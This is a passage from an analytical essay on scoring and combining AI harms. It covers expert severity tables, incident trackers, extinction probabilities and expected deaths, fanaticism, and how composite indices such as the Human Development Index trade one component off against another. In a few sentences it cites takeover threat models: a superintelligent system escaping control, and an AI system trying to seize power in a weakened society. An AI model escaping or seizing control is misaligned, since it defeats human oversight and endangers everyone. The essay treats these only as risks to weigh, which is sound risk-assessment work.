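If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study. Suppose a hiring tool discriminates widely (level 3), leaks the data of 500 applicants (level 2) and costs rejected applicants $150 million in wages (level 4). It scores 4, the same as a tool that costs people $150 million and causes no other harm.

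This rule avoids some of the difficulties of adding harms together. Assessors don't have to decide how much a privacy breach adds to an act of discrimination, and they don't count a power cut that kills hospital patients twice, as damage to infrastructure and as deaths. A low level in one column also cannot offset a high level in another, which answers part of Mantelero's objection to composite indices. But Mantelero wants a separate result for each right, and this rule keeps only the highest level.

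The rule also ignores how many kinds of harm a risk causes. A risk that reaches level 3 in all ten columns scores lower than one that reaches level 4 in a single column. The rule still depends on comparing columns, because it assumes that level 4 in one is worse than level 3 in another. The table puts a loss of $150 million at level 4 and institutionalised discrimination at level 3, so it ranks the loss as worse, though many people would reverse that order.

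Because the table rates financial losses so severely, a harm's score will often depend on its financial cost. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts focused on financial harm because it was easier to quantify, and the comments support this. The expert who expected discrimination to cost $20 billion a year used the financial column to rate an injustice. Kaminski feared something similar, but in this case the quantifiable part of the harm raised discrimination's score.

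### Harms without a column

One of the 24 risks is that people will mistreat AI systems that can suffer. None of the ten columns covers harm to an AI system, so experts were told to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate, which they found difficult. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk was nothing, but thought that in the remaining cases the suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Another expected the real harm to come from people making bad decisions because they wrongly believe that AI systems have feelings.

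Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn readers not to take its low ratings to mean it is unimportant. That was the right decision, but other omissions are harder to notice. For example, the table has no column for animals, and the researchers say their study probably undercounts harm to them.

Overreliance on AI may be another harm that the table underrates. The study defines it broadly, to include emotional dependence on chatbots, weaker social ties and unsafe use in emergencies. Overreliance ranked 8th when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24, but 20th by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick vivid risks from outside their own field, or may care about something that the table does not fully capture. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because the table has no column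 for psychological harm. Harm to lonely teenagers, for example, would clearly pass level 2 only if one of them died.

Experts choosing three risks may consider how neglected each one is as well as how severe. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%). Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity but not among the five most common concerns.

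Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study to reach agreement on the severity table. This could close the gap between levels 4 and 5 and add the missing columns. It would help less in deciding how many deaths are as bad as apartheid, because expertise in AI doesn't make someone an authority on that question. Of the experts who gave their region, 79% came from North America or Europe and two people came from Africa. Jecker and colleagues' complaint about who speaks for humanity would also apply to these experts' table.

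### Rating one incident at a time

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also builds on the CSET framework, but rates harms that have already happened. A language model reads the reports in a public database of AI incidents and gives each incident a level from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories. Ten come from CSET's work, and the tracker adds psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs).

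The tracker keeps the 13 ratings separate, so a wrongful arrest might be rated severe for the victim's rights, minor for their finances and negligible for the environment. "Severe" therefore does not have to mean the same thing in every category, as long as nobody adds the categories together. Adding them would also count many incidents more than once. "Negligible" cannot be treated as zero either, because it covers both trivial harm and no reported harm of a given type.

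Rating incidents one at a time makes some harms look smaller. Suppose scammers use AI to steal $50,000 from each of 10,000 people. By the thresholds in the Delphi study, each theft is a minor incident, while the combined loss of $500 million is severe. Both ratings are valid, but a reader who compares the tracker's levels with the survey's is comparing single events with five-year totals. MIT also warns that the tracker misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as worker displacement.

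According to MIT, the language model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. This is encouraging about the model, but the reliability of the ratings depends on how often two experts agree. Even perfect agreement would show only that everyone reads the categories the same way, not that a severe loss of privacy is as bad as a severe injury.

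### Starting from deaths

Another approach is to define the severity levels for one kind of harm first, then translate other harms into those levels. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research organisation. The method adapts techniques engineers use to estimate the chance of rare accidents in nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors trace the paths by which an AI system could cause harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card with overall risk figures.

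The method defines six severity levels by ranges of deaths and uses "isolevels" to translate those ranges into other kinds of harm. Because it explicitly matches each harm to a range of deaths, a critic can see which comparison to dispute. The Delphi table, by contrast, doesn't show whether its designers matched apartheid with the deaths beside it, with the financial losses, or with neither.

A table of this kind can also imply a consistent price per death. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because nobody has the data to estimate new and rare events precisely. Suppose the thresholds for deaths and financial loss both rise tenfold at each level. If 10 deaths match $100 million, then 100 deaths match $1 billion and 1,000 match $10 billion, so the implied price is $10 million per death at every level. The price varies in the Delphi table because its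 columns increase by different factors.

However, the value of this consistency depends on how well the harms were equated in the first place. Money can grow tenfold from one level to the next, but it is unclear what ten times as much discrimination would be. A designer could multiply the number of victims by ten, but would still have to decide how many wrongful arrests are equivalent to one death, and nobody had that number to begin with. An error in it would carry over to every level and then into the combined figures on the report card. This would be worse than in the incident tracker, where a doubtful level for one harm doesn't affect the other 12.

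### Using only the order of the levels

AI Harmonics, a framework for ranking AI harms from data on past incidents, uses only the order of severity levels, so it does not have to assume that the levels are evenly spaced or put a dollar value on a death. This is an advantage for harms such as humiliation, where any figure would be a guess.

Comparing different kinds of incidents requires putting them in a common order. If one person puts institutionalised discrimination above a $150 million loss and another puts it below, their rankings of incidents may differ even though neither has assigned a numerical score.

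A single score can also treat severity levels as numbers without anyone noticing. In the MIT FutureTech example, the shares of the points at or above levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 80%, 50%, 20% and 5%. These sum to 1.55, and adding 1 gives 2.55, the mean severity from before. The sum counts each step up the scale equally, so it ranks risks just as the average does, even though it appears to use only the order of the levels. Relying on order alone requires comparing the four shares separately and accepting that some pairs of risks will stay unranked.

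## Whether the chance of catastrophe can be added to measured harms

The Delphi table rates extinction no higher than a $100 billion loss, but a sum of expected deaths has no upper limit. Critics therefore fear that such a sum would make present harms look negligible, and the arithmetic mostly supports this concern.

### How extinction dominates a total

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A small chance of extinction and a larger one give very different numbers of expected deaths:

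0.1% × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million deaths

10% × 8.2 billion = 820 million deaths

Suppose a panel agrees on exchange rates and decides that all the present harms AI will do between now and 2100 are as bad as 1 million deaths. The figure is invented, but it isn't low. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses for 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Even if AI caused losses of that size every year until 2100, they would equal only about 113,000 deaths at the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per death. Most of the 1 million would be left to cover other harms, such as discrimination and wrongful arrests.

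Extinction outweighs all these present harms if its probability is above 1 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 8,200. The total is 9.2 million expected deaths if the chance of extinction is 0.1%, and 821 million if it is 10%. A panel member who raises their estimate from 0.1% to 0.12% adds 1.6 million expected deaths, more than all the present harms together. Halving every present harm would reduce the total by about 5% if the chance of extinction is 0.1%, and by 0.06% if it is 10%.

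Measured harms and the chance of catastrophe have to cover the same period before they can be added. Incident counts are usually annual, while forecasts of extinction often run to 2100. Comparing the two directly overstates the importance of extinction by a factor of about 74, the number of years until 2100.

These figures also leave out future generations. If humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, with an average lifespan of 80 years, roughly 100 trillion more people would live. If they count as losses, any chance of extinction above 1 in 100 million would outweigh the panel's 1 million deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing people from ever existing harms them. Discounting would also give future deaths less weight. At the 5% a year that Tengs and Graham used, a death in 2100 counts for less than 3% of a death today.

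### Estimates of the probability

The real estimates differ by far more than 0.02 percentage points. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts a similar question. Each expert gave one answer assuming slow AI progress until 2030 and another assuming rapid progress.

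In 2023, AI researchers answered a broader question about the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of their 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Individual researchers and executives have also given estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several of them in September 2026. That month, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). He meant over the next ten years and thought the current risk was low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, 2026).

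| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Experts in the same tournament (median) | Same | 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress (median) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
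| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress (median) | Same | 2100 | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | "Catastrophic outcome" | None given | 10% to 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | "Doom" | None given | 10% to 20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | None given | 99.99% |

Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, told people not to trust any such number but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

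The panel can't simply multiply these percentages by 8.2 billion, because they refer to different outcomes. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity kills 820 million people, so the 2026 experts' 2% means at least 16 million expected deaths and their 10% means at least 82 million. The researchers' 5% is harder to use because it includes futures in which humans permanently lose control of their affairs but nobody dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that need separate arguments. A single scale would also need to set how many deaths count as equivalent to disempowerment, and it is hard to see where anyone would get that number.

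Even a single survey can give very different totals for expected harm, depending on whether the mean or the median is used. Giving every researcher's estimate equal weight means using the mean, 16.2%, which is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If all of that probability is treated as the chance of extinction, the mean implies about 1.3 billion expected deaths and the median 410 million.

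The 2026 panel's slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, already looks dated. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, describes OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 of an AI-generated solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem, which reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents. Klainerman still calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone, since such feats don't show that AI can keep improving itself without human help. This is a fair objection to predictions of extinction that depend on AI improving itself, but it has less force against those that don't, such as a person using AI to design a pathogen.

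### How averages and counts can hide catastrophe

A different scale can produce the opposite problem. Suppose harm A is certain to kill 50 people (level 3 in the Delphi table). Harm B has a 10% chance of killing just over a million people (level 5) and otherwise does negligible harm (level 1).

| | Mean severity | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 3 | 50 |
| Harm B | 10% × 5 + 90% × 1 = 1.4 | About 100,000 |

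Harm A is more than twice as bad as harm B by mean severity, but harm B is about 2,000 times as bad by expected deaths, even though both comparisons use the same facts and probabilities.

Harm B would score above harm A only if it had more than a 50% chance of killing a million people. Extinction is also at level 5, so a 49% chance of human extinction would score 2.96, below the certain death of 50 people.

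The reversal happens because deaths multiply from one level to the next, while the level numbers go up by only one. The level number therefore works roughly like a logarithm, the power to which ten must be raised to give a number. The logarithm of 50 is about 1.7 and that of a million is 6. If we treat harm B's mild outcome as a single death, with a logarithm of 0, its 10% chance of a million deaths gives an average logarithm of 0.6, which corresponds to about 4 deaths. Averaging levels can shrink harm B in much the same way.

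Counts of past incidents are poor evidence about the chance of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) contrasts the more than 1,000 cases in a public incident database with existential risks, which by definition leave no chance to learn from the mistake. No database will ever contain a case of human extinction. Even for catastrophes that people would survive to record, a short history reveals little. If the annual chance of one is 1%, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without it, and if the annual chance is 0.1%, the figure is about 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence about which annual chance is correct.

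The way a scale combines harms can determine which risk it obscures. A panel could average severity levels to keep present harms visible, or add expected deaths to make catastrophe dominate, and describe either choice as technical.

### Guesses and frequencies

One reply to the burial argument is that a judged probability should not be in the sum at all. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", and the evidence suggests that expert surveys are not much more reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI, so nobody can tell how well calibrated they are. In one survey, the median date shifted by more than 69 years when researchers were asked about the full automation of labour instead of machines that could do most human jobs.

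Estimates of the chance of extinction also depend on how the question is worded. In research for the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. For a population of 8.2 billion, those estimates correspond to 410 million and about 550 expected deaths.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began, about three times the AI researchers' average. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about extinction than most, although the wording of the question also differed slightly between the two groups.

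Track records do not settle whose estimate to use. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters underestimated it more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is only a weak reason to distrust the lowest estimates of AI risk, because someone who misjudged benchmark scores could still be right that humanity will survive.

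Because people disagree about the chance of catastrophe, a ministry might ask AI systems instead. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates. However, 18% of the explanations mentioned sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating a kind of average of what people have written. Their agreement should not reassure the ministry much, because models that learned from the same surveys provide far fewer than 241 independent estimates.

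Saeri and colleagues also describe their Delphi results as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

All this shows that the estimates are poor, but not that the right probability is below 1 in 8,200, the point at which the panel's present harms would outweigh extinction. Leaving extinction out of the sum treats its probability as zero, and few of the critics would defend that figure. Insurers and military planners also have to act on probabilities estimated by judgment when they have no past cases to count.

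The reply is more convincing as an objection to printing one total. Suppose the panel is confident that present harms are equivalent to 900,000 to 1.1 million deaths, and puts the chance of extinction between 0.1% and 10%. The total then lies between 9.1 million and about 821 million. Nearly all of that range comes from the guess about extinction, so measuring discrimination more precisely would hardly narrow it.

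### Fanaticism

Another reply is that any theory that lets a minute chance of a vast harm outweigh everything else is flawed. Philosophers call such theories fanatical. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defines fanaticism in terms of gains, as the view that a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than a certain good outcome, however tiny the chance and however good the outcome. The same idea applies to harms.

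Fanaticism is hard to avoid, even though it sounds absurd. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A version of their argument for harms starts with 50 certain deaths. A 99% chance of 500 deaths seems worse than that, and a 98% chance of 5,000 deaths seems worse again. We can keep multiplying the deaths by ten and cutting the probability by a hundredth of its value. After 2,000 steps, the probability is about 1 in 540 million. If every step made things worse, this remote chance of a vast number of deaths must be worse than 50 certain deaths.

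One way to reject the conclusion is to say that at some step, ten times as many deaths did not make up for a slightly lower probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The other is to deny that if X is worse than Y, and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z. They find every option unattractive. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, partly because people who reject it can end up basing choices on facts they could never affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt.

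If only people alive today count, though, the chain ends after eight steps, at a 92% probability of 5 billion deaths, because a ninth step would need more people than exist. A 1-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to about 8 expected deaths, too few to swamp the measured harms. Tiny probabilities can dominate the total only if far more lives are at stake than the present population, for example because the scale counts trillions of future people.

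Most of the estimates in the table are also not tiny. It isn't fanatical for a building inspector to worry about a 2% chance that a tower will collapse. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5% can likewise reject fanaticism and still think extinction is the larger risk.

The worry does return when a single decision barely changes the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a grant would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million. It would prevent 820 expected deaths, but it would almost certainly not affect whether extinction happens. Some people will see this as a reason to fund something more reliable. But seat belts are worth wearing even though they are very unlikely to save a life on any one journey, and a government can consider the effect of its whole safety policy rather than one grant at a time.

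### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related difficulty in a 2009 paper on climate change. Past data cannot show exactly how extreme warming might become, so the probabilities of terrible outcomes may fall only slowly as the outcomes get worse. Statisticians call this a fat tail. If the harm grows as fast as the probability shrinks, every step adds the same amount to the expected harm:

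1/1,000 × 1,000 + 1/10,000 × 10,000 + 1/100,000 × 100,000 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum has no finite total. If the probability instead fell a hundredfold each time the harm grew tenfold, the terms would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and would add up to about 1.11.

Weitzman's model concerned consumption rather than deaths. As consumption falls towards zero, the loss of welfare in the model grows without limit, and with a fat tail the expected loss becomes infinite. This result, which he called the dismal theorem, implies that society should be willing to give up nearly everything today to make the future slightly safer. To get a usable answer, an economist has to assume a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, and the answer depends heavily on that limit. The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the tail and people's aversion to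 risk.

A scale for AI harms that counts only deaths among living people already has a limit of 8.2 billion. The theorem would matter if the panel decided that the end of humanity was infinitely bad. The total would then be infinite whether the chance of extinction was 0.1% or 10%, so the scale could not show progress in reducing either that chance or discrimination.

A 5% chance of losing 8.2 billion people comes to 410 million expected deaths. For anyone who accepts the 5%, catastrophic risk therefore dwarfs the measured harms, even if they reject Weitzman's fat-tailed model.

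### Risk removed for the money

A more practical reply is that budgets should depend on how much risk the next unit of effort removes, not on total risk. Suppose $10 million would pay either for audits of hiring and bail software or for research on preventing extinction. The audits would prevent harm equal to 20 deaths, and the research would remove one-millionth of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is.

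| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths the research prevents | Harm the audits prevent, in deaths | Better use of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 820 | 20 | Research |
| 0.1% | 8.2 | 20 | Audits |

If the research removed only one-billionth of the risk, it would prevent less than one expected death even at a 10% chance of extinction, and the audits would be the better use of the money at either probability. So the reply is right that 820 million expected deaths don't by themselves justify spending anything on preventing extinction.

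However, the reply supports critics of extinction research less than they might hope, because the disagreement about probability still changes the ranking and the panel now has to estimate a second number that nobody can count. Some auditors can at least check how many unfair decisions they prevented, but researchers who lower the chance of extinction by one-millionth of its value will never be able to observe the difference.

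### Harms that make each other worse

All these sums treat present harms and catastrophe as separate items. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could help cause the catastrophe. On the usual "decisive" view, the catastrophe arrives suddenly, for example when a superintelligent system escapes control. On the "accumulative" view, smaller disruptions weaken society for years, until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

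Kasirzadeh illustrates the second view with an imagined world in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and hackers use household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Each problem might be manageable alone, but together they leave society fragile.

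*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops a similar idea, that interacting harms do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, for example, that a city's hospitals have 100 spare beds. A cyberattack sends them 70 patients, and a fault in the software that runs the power grid sends them 60. If only one of these happened, every patient would get a bed. If both happen in the same week, 30 patients go without, but adding the shortages measured for each event separately would give zero.

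Bales thinks the main danger is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest that weakens governments. Repeated emergencies can use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people with private doctors and gated communities may feel little pressure to help, while disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what to do. A small group could then gain permanent power, or people could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that they can't take them back. A society weakened in these ways would also find it harder to stop an AI system that tried to seize power.

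If this is right, a single scale should give a present harm credit for the catastrophe it makes more likely:

full harm = direct harm + (increase in the chance of catastrophe × size of the catastrophe)

Suppose a disinformation campaign does direct harm equal to 10 deaths and raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. In a population of 8.2 billion, that added risk equals 82 expected deaths, so the campaign's total harm is 92. Extinction risk no longer dwarfs this present harm, because most of the campaign's total now comes from its own effect on that risk.

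This would move some present harms much further up the scale than others. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. Disinformation might rise a long way, while a wrongful arrest that weakens no institution would stay where it was. People who campaign against wrongful arrests might also dislike the reasoning, since they object to what an arrest does to the person arrested, whether or not it makes collapse more likely.

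The sum would also count some deaths twice if the panel's 10% chance of extinction and the disinformation column both included deaths from catastrophes that grow out of disinformation. Separating overlapping risks would be difficult. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel how much of the total risk of global catastrophe came from AI, the median expert's answer was about two-thirds if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Some experts argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers from other sources would remain substantial without AI.

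Neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales estimates how likely these interactions are, and Bales aims only to show that they are plausible enough to investigate. Sienicki and Sienicki add that evidence for one step towards catastrophe is not evidence for the whole path, and they reject a single equation for all paths. The example of Covid is mixed evidence, because the crisis exhausted institutions but they did not collapse.

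Interactions can even reduce harm. Bales mentions that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which could prevent other harms. Suppose an accident kills 50 people and prompts governments to adopt rules that lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million. Those rules prevent 820 expected deaths, so a scale using the formula would score the accident at 50 − 820 = −770 and count it as a benefit.

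## What composite indices do to the things they combine

A composite index normalises, weights and combines several indicators into one score. It can keep extinction from dominating the total by giving every indicator the same limited range. If a panel scores catastrophic risk and discrimination from 0 to 100 and takes a plain average, neither can add more than 50 points. But the panel still has to decide how much less of one harm makes up for more of another, and that decision is easy to miss in an index.

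### Normalising, weighting and testing

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which it wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes ten steps for building an index. The first is to work out what the index should measure, and the last is to present the results. Unlike things become comparable in the middle steps, starting with normalisation, which removes the original units. A common method is called min-max:

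normalised score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Index-makers can instead use each country's rank, which discards the size of the gaps, or its distance from the average in standard deviations.

Suppose a ministry compares countries by wrongful arrests from faulty face matches, which range from 0 to 100, and by losses from AI fraud, which range from zero to $1 billion. It rescales both to run from 0 to 1 and gives them equal weight. One arrest then adds as much to a country's score as $10 million of fraud. If one country loses $10 billion to fraud the next year and nothing else changes, one arrest will add as much as $100 million of fraud. The ministry could prevent such jumps by fixing the limits of each range in advance, but the choice of limits would still determine how much fraud counts the same as one arrest.

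The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. Most indices weight every indicator equally, which is also a judgement. An equally weighted index with five indicators of privacy and one of catastrophic risk gives privacy five-sixths of the weight. Experts can instead divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, though the OECD thinks this becomes too demanding with more than about a dozen. Index-makers sometimes give more weight to indicators with better data. The OECD warns that this favours whatever is easy to measure, and Kaminski feared that dignity and autonomy would be neglected for the same reason.

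Because people can dispute all these choices, the OECD advises index-makers to vary them and see how far the rankings move. They can leave out an indicator, normalise differently, change the weights or use another formula. Reporting that a country could rank anywhere from 3rd to 9th, for example, is more informative than reporting that it ranks 5th. But if every version of the index omits psychological harm, the versions may agree closely and still all be wrong.

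### How a good score offsets a bad one

After weighting, the index-maker has to combine the scores. For two scores x₁ and x₂ with equal weights, the usual formulas are:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂) ÷ 2

geometric mean = √(x₁ × x₂)

With more scores, the geometric mean multiplies all n of them and takes the nth root. A third option is to report only the lowest score. Suppose two companies receive safety scores out of 10 for preventing discrimination and for preventing catastrophe:

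| | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company P | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Company Q | 9 and 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The formulas differ in compensation, which is how far a good score can offset a bad one. Under the arithmetic mean, a point gained in one area makes up for a point lost in any other. Under the geometric mean, the gain needed to offset a loss depends on the scores. If Company Q's lower score falls slightly, its higher score has to rise about nine times as much to keep the mean at 3. The minimum allows no compensation, but it also stays the same when any area other than the weakest improves. This is similar to the rule in the MIT-led survey that a risk takes the level of its worst harm.

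An average can hide a present harm even when the index excludes catastrophic risk. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, raised this problem in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), with the example of a face recognition system that works well overall but fails badly for one group. Suppose a system is 98% accurate for nine-tenths of the population and 60% accurate for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%, so it scores higher than a system that is 94% accurate for everyone.

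The geometric mean penalizes a very low score without ignoring the others, which makes it a good compromise only if high scores are good. If the numbers in the table measured harm instead of safety, Company Q, with scores of 9 and 1, would have a geometric mean of 3 and look less harmful than Company P, with 5 and 5. A geometric mean of harms therefore favours a company whose harm is severe but concentrated in one area, which is presumably the reverse of what its designer wanted.

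### The price of a year of life in the Human Development Index

The best-known change from one mean to the other had an unwelcome side effect. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. It combines life expectancy, education and income, so that people would stop judging countries by income alone. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the formulas before and after 2010:

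old HDI = (L + S + Y) ÷ 3

new HDI = (L × S × Y)^(1/3)

L, S and Y are the min-max scores for life expectancy, schooling and income. The index takes the logarithm of income before scoring it, so an extra $1,000 raises the score more in a poor country than in a rich one. The UNDP switched to the geometric mean because the old formula treated the three dimensions as perfect substitutes.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Martin Ravallion (2011), then director of the World Bank's development research group, calculated the value that the index's new formula implied for an extra year of life expectancy. This value is the rise in income that would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. It was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, $5.51 in Liberia, the next lowest, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The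 highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest.

If Zimbabwe had adopted a policy that cut average life expectancy by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents a person, its Human Development Index score would have gone up. Ravallion points out that a poor country's score could improve with slight economic growth even while its health system collapsed.

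The reason lies in the formulas. For small changes, they imply these values for a year of life expectancy:

old value = income × ln(maximum income ÷ minimum income) ÷ (maximum life expectancy − minimum life expectancy)

new value = income × ln(income ÷ minimum income) ÷ (life expectancy − minimum life expectancy)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the minimums and maximums are the limits that the index uses for normalisation. Suppose these are $100 and $100,000 for income, and 20 and 85 years for life expectancy:

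| | Income | Life expectancy | Old value of a year | New value of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | $110 | 50 | About $12 | About $0.35 |
| Rich country | $50,000 | 80 | About $5,300 | About $5,200 |

Under the old formula, a year of life was worth the same share of income everywhere, about 11% with these limits. Under the new one, that share falls toward zero as income approaches the minimum, because ln(income ÷ minimum income) approaches zero. As with Company Q, the geometric mean rewards any improvement in the weakest score. In the poorest countries that score was income, so a few cents of extra income could make up for a lost year of life. Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries.

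Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the index for the UNDP, replied that such money values were not relevant to it and that calculating them was "incorrect". Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this puzzling, because Rodríguez also agreed that assuming constant trade-offs was a deficiency of the old index. Ravallion seems right, since someone who changes a formula because of its trade-offs can't then dismiss the trade-offs in the new one. The defence would be stronger if people used the HDI only to compare countries and never to judge policies, but the UNDP itself has documented the index's influence on policymakers.

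Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, also finds that the new HDI valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns, and proposes an alternative. But a later paper, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, finds that the kind of index Ravallion favoured had more sensible trade-offs but less sensible rankings than the HDI. The paper tries to combine the advantages of both by removing the assumptions that caused the odd results.

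Anyone building an index of AI risk would face a similar problem. A designer might choose the geometric mean so that good work on fairness could not make up for recklessness about catastrophe. But the geometric mean does this by making the index most sensitive to changes in the lowest score. If a company had almost no plan for controlling advanced AI, a trivial improvement to that plan could therefore offset a serious decline in fairness.

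### Why a component's weight differs from its influence

The weights themselves can also mislead. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, and gives each a weight of one-third. Suppose the three scores are unrelated, but the variance of the publication scores, a measure of how much they differ between people, is seven times that of the others. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variation in the final scores, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (Paruolo and colleagues print 1/63 for the last two, apparently a slip, since the shares of unrelated components have to add up to 1.)

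The dean could rescale the scores so that they all vary equally, but this only helps if the scores are unrelated. Suppose better teachers also tend to be better administrators, with a correlation of 0.7. Teaching and administration then each account for 66% of the variation in the final scores, and publications for 23%. The shares add up to more than 100% because teaching and administration overlap. The formula still gives each component a weight of one third, but a researcher would have good reason to complain that publications affect the ranking much less than the other two.

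Paruolo and colleagues found this problem in published indices. In the 2009 HDI, the weights of the four indicators ranged from 11% to 33%, but each indicator accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in countries' scores. The indicators were so closely related that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, the components for the use of resources and for a sustainable world had equal weights, but the first accounted for 67% of the variation and the second for only 9%, because some components tended to fall when others rose. The 2010 HDI, whose formula gave Ravallion such strange prices, was much better balanced by this test. Its three components had equal weights and roughly equal influence.

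Index-makers can't always fix the mismatch by choosing better weights. In four of the indices that Paruolo and colleagues examined, giving every component its announced importance would have required negative weights on some indicators, so doing better on those indicators would lower the score.

The ministry's panel gave catastrophe a weight of 0.4 in its index of AI harm. If the panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe barely changes from year to year while fraud losses swing widely, most of the movement in the index will come from fraud. A reader who knows the weights may then wrongly attribute a rise from 61 to 64 mainly to catastrophe.

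### The AI Safety Index

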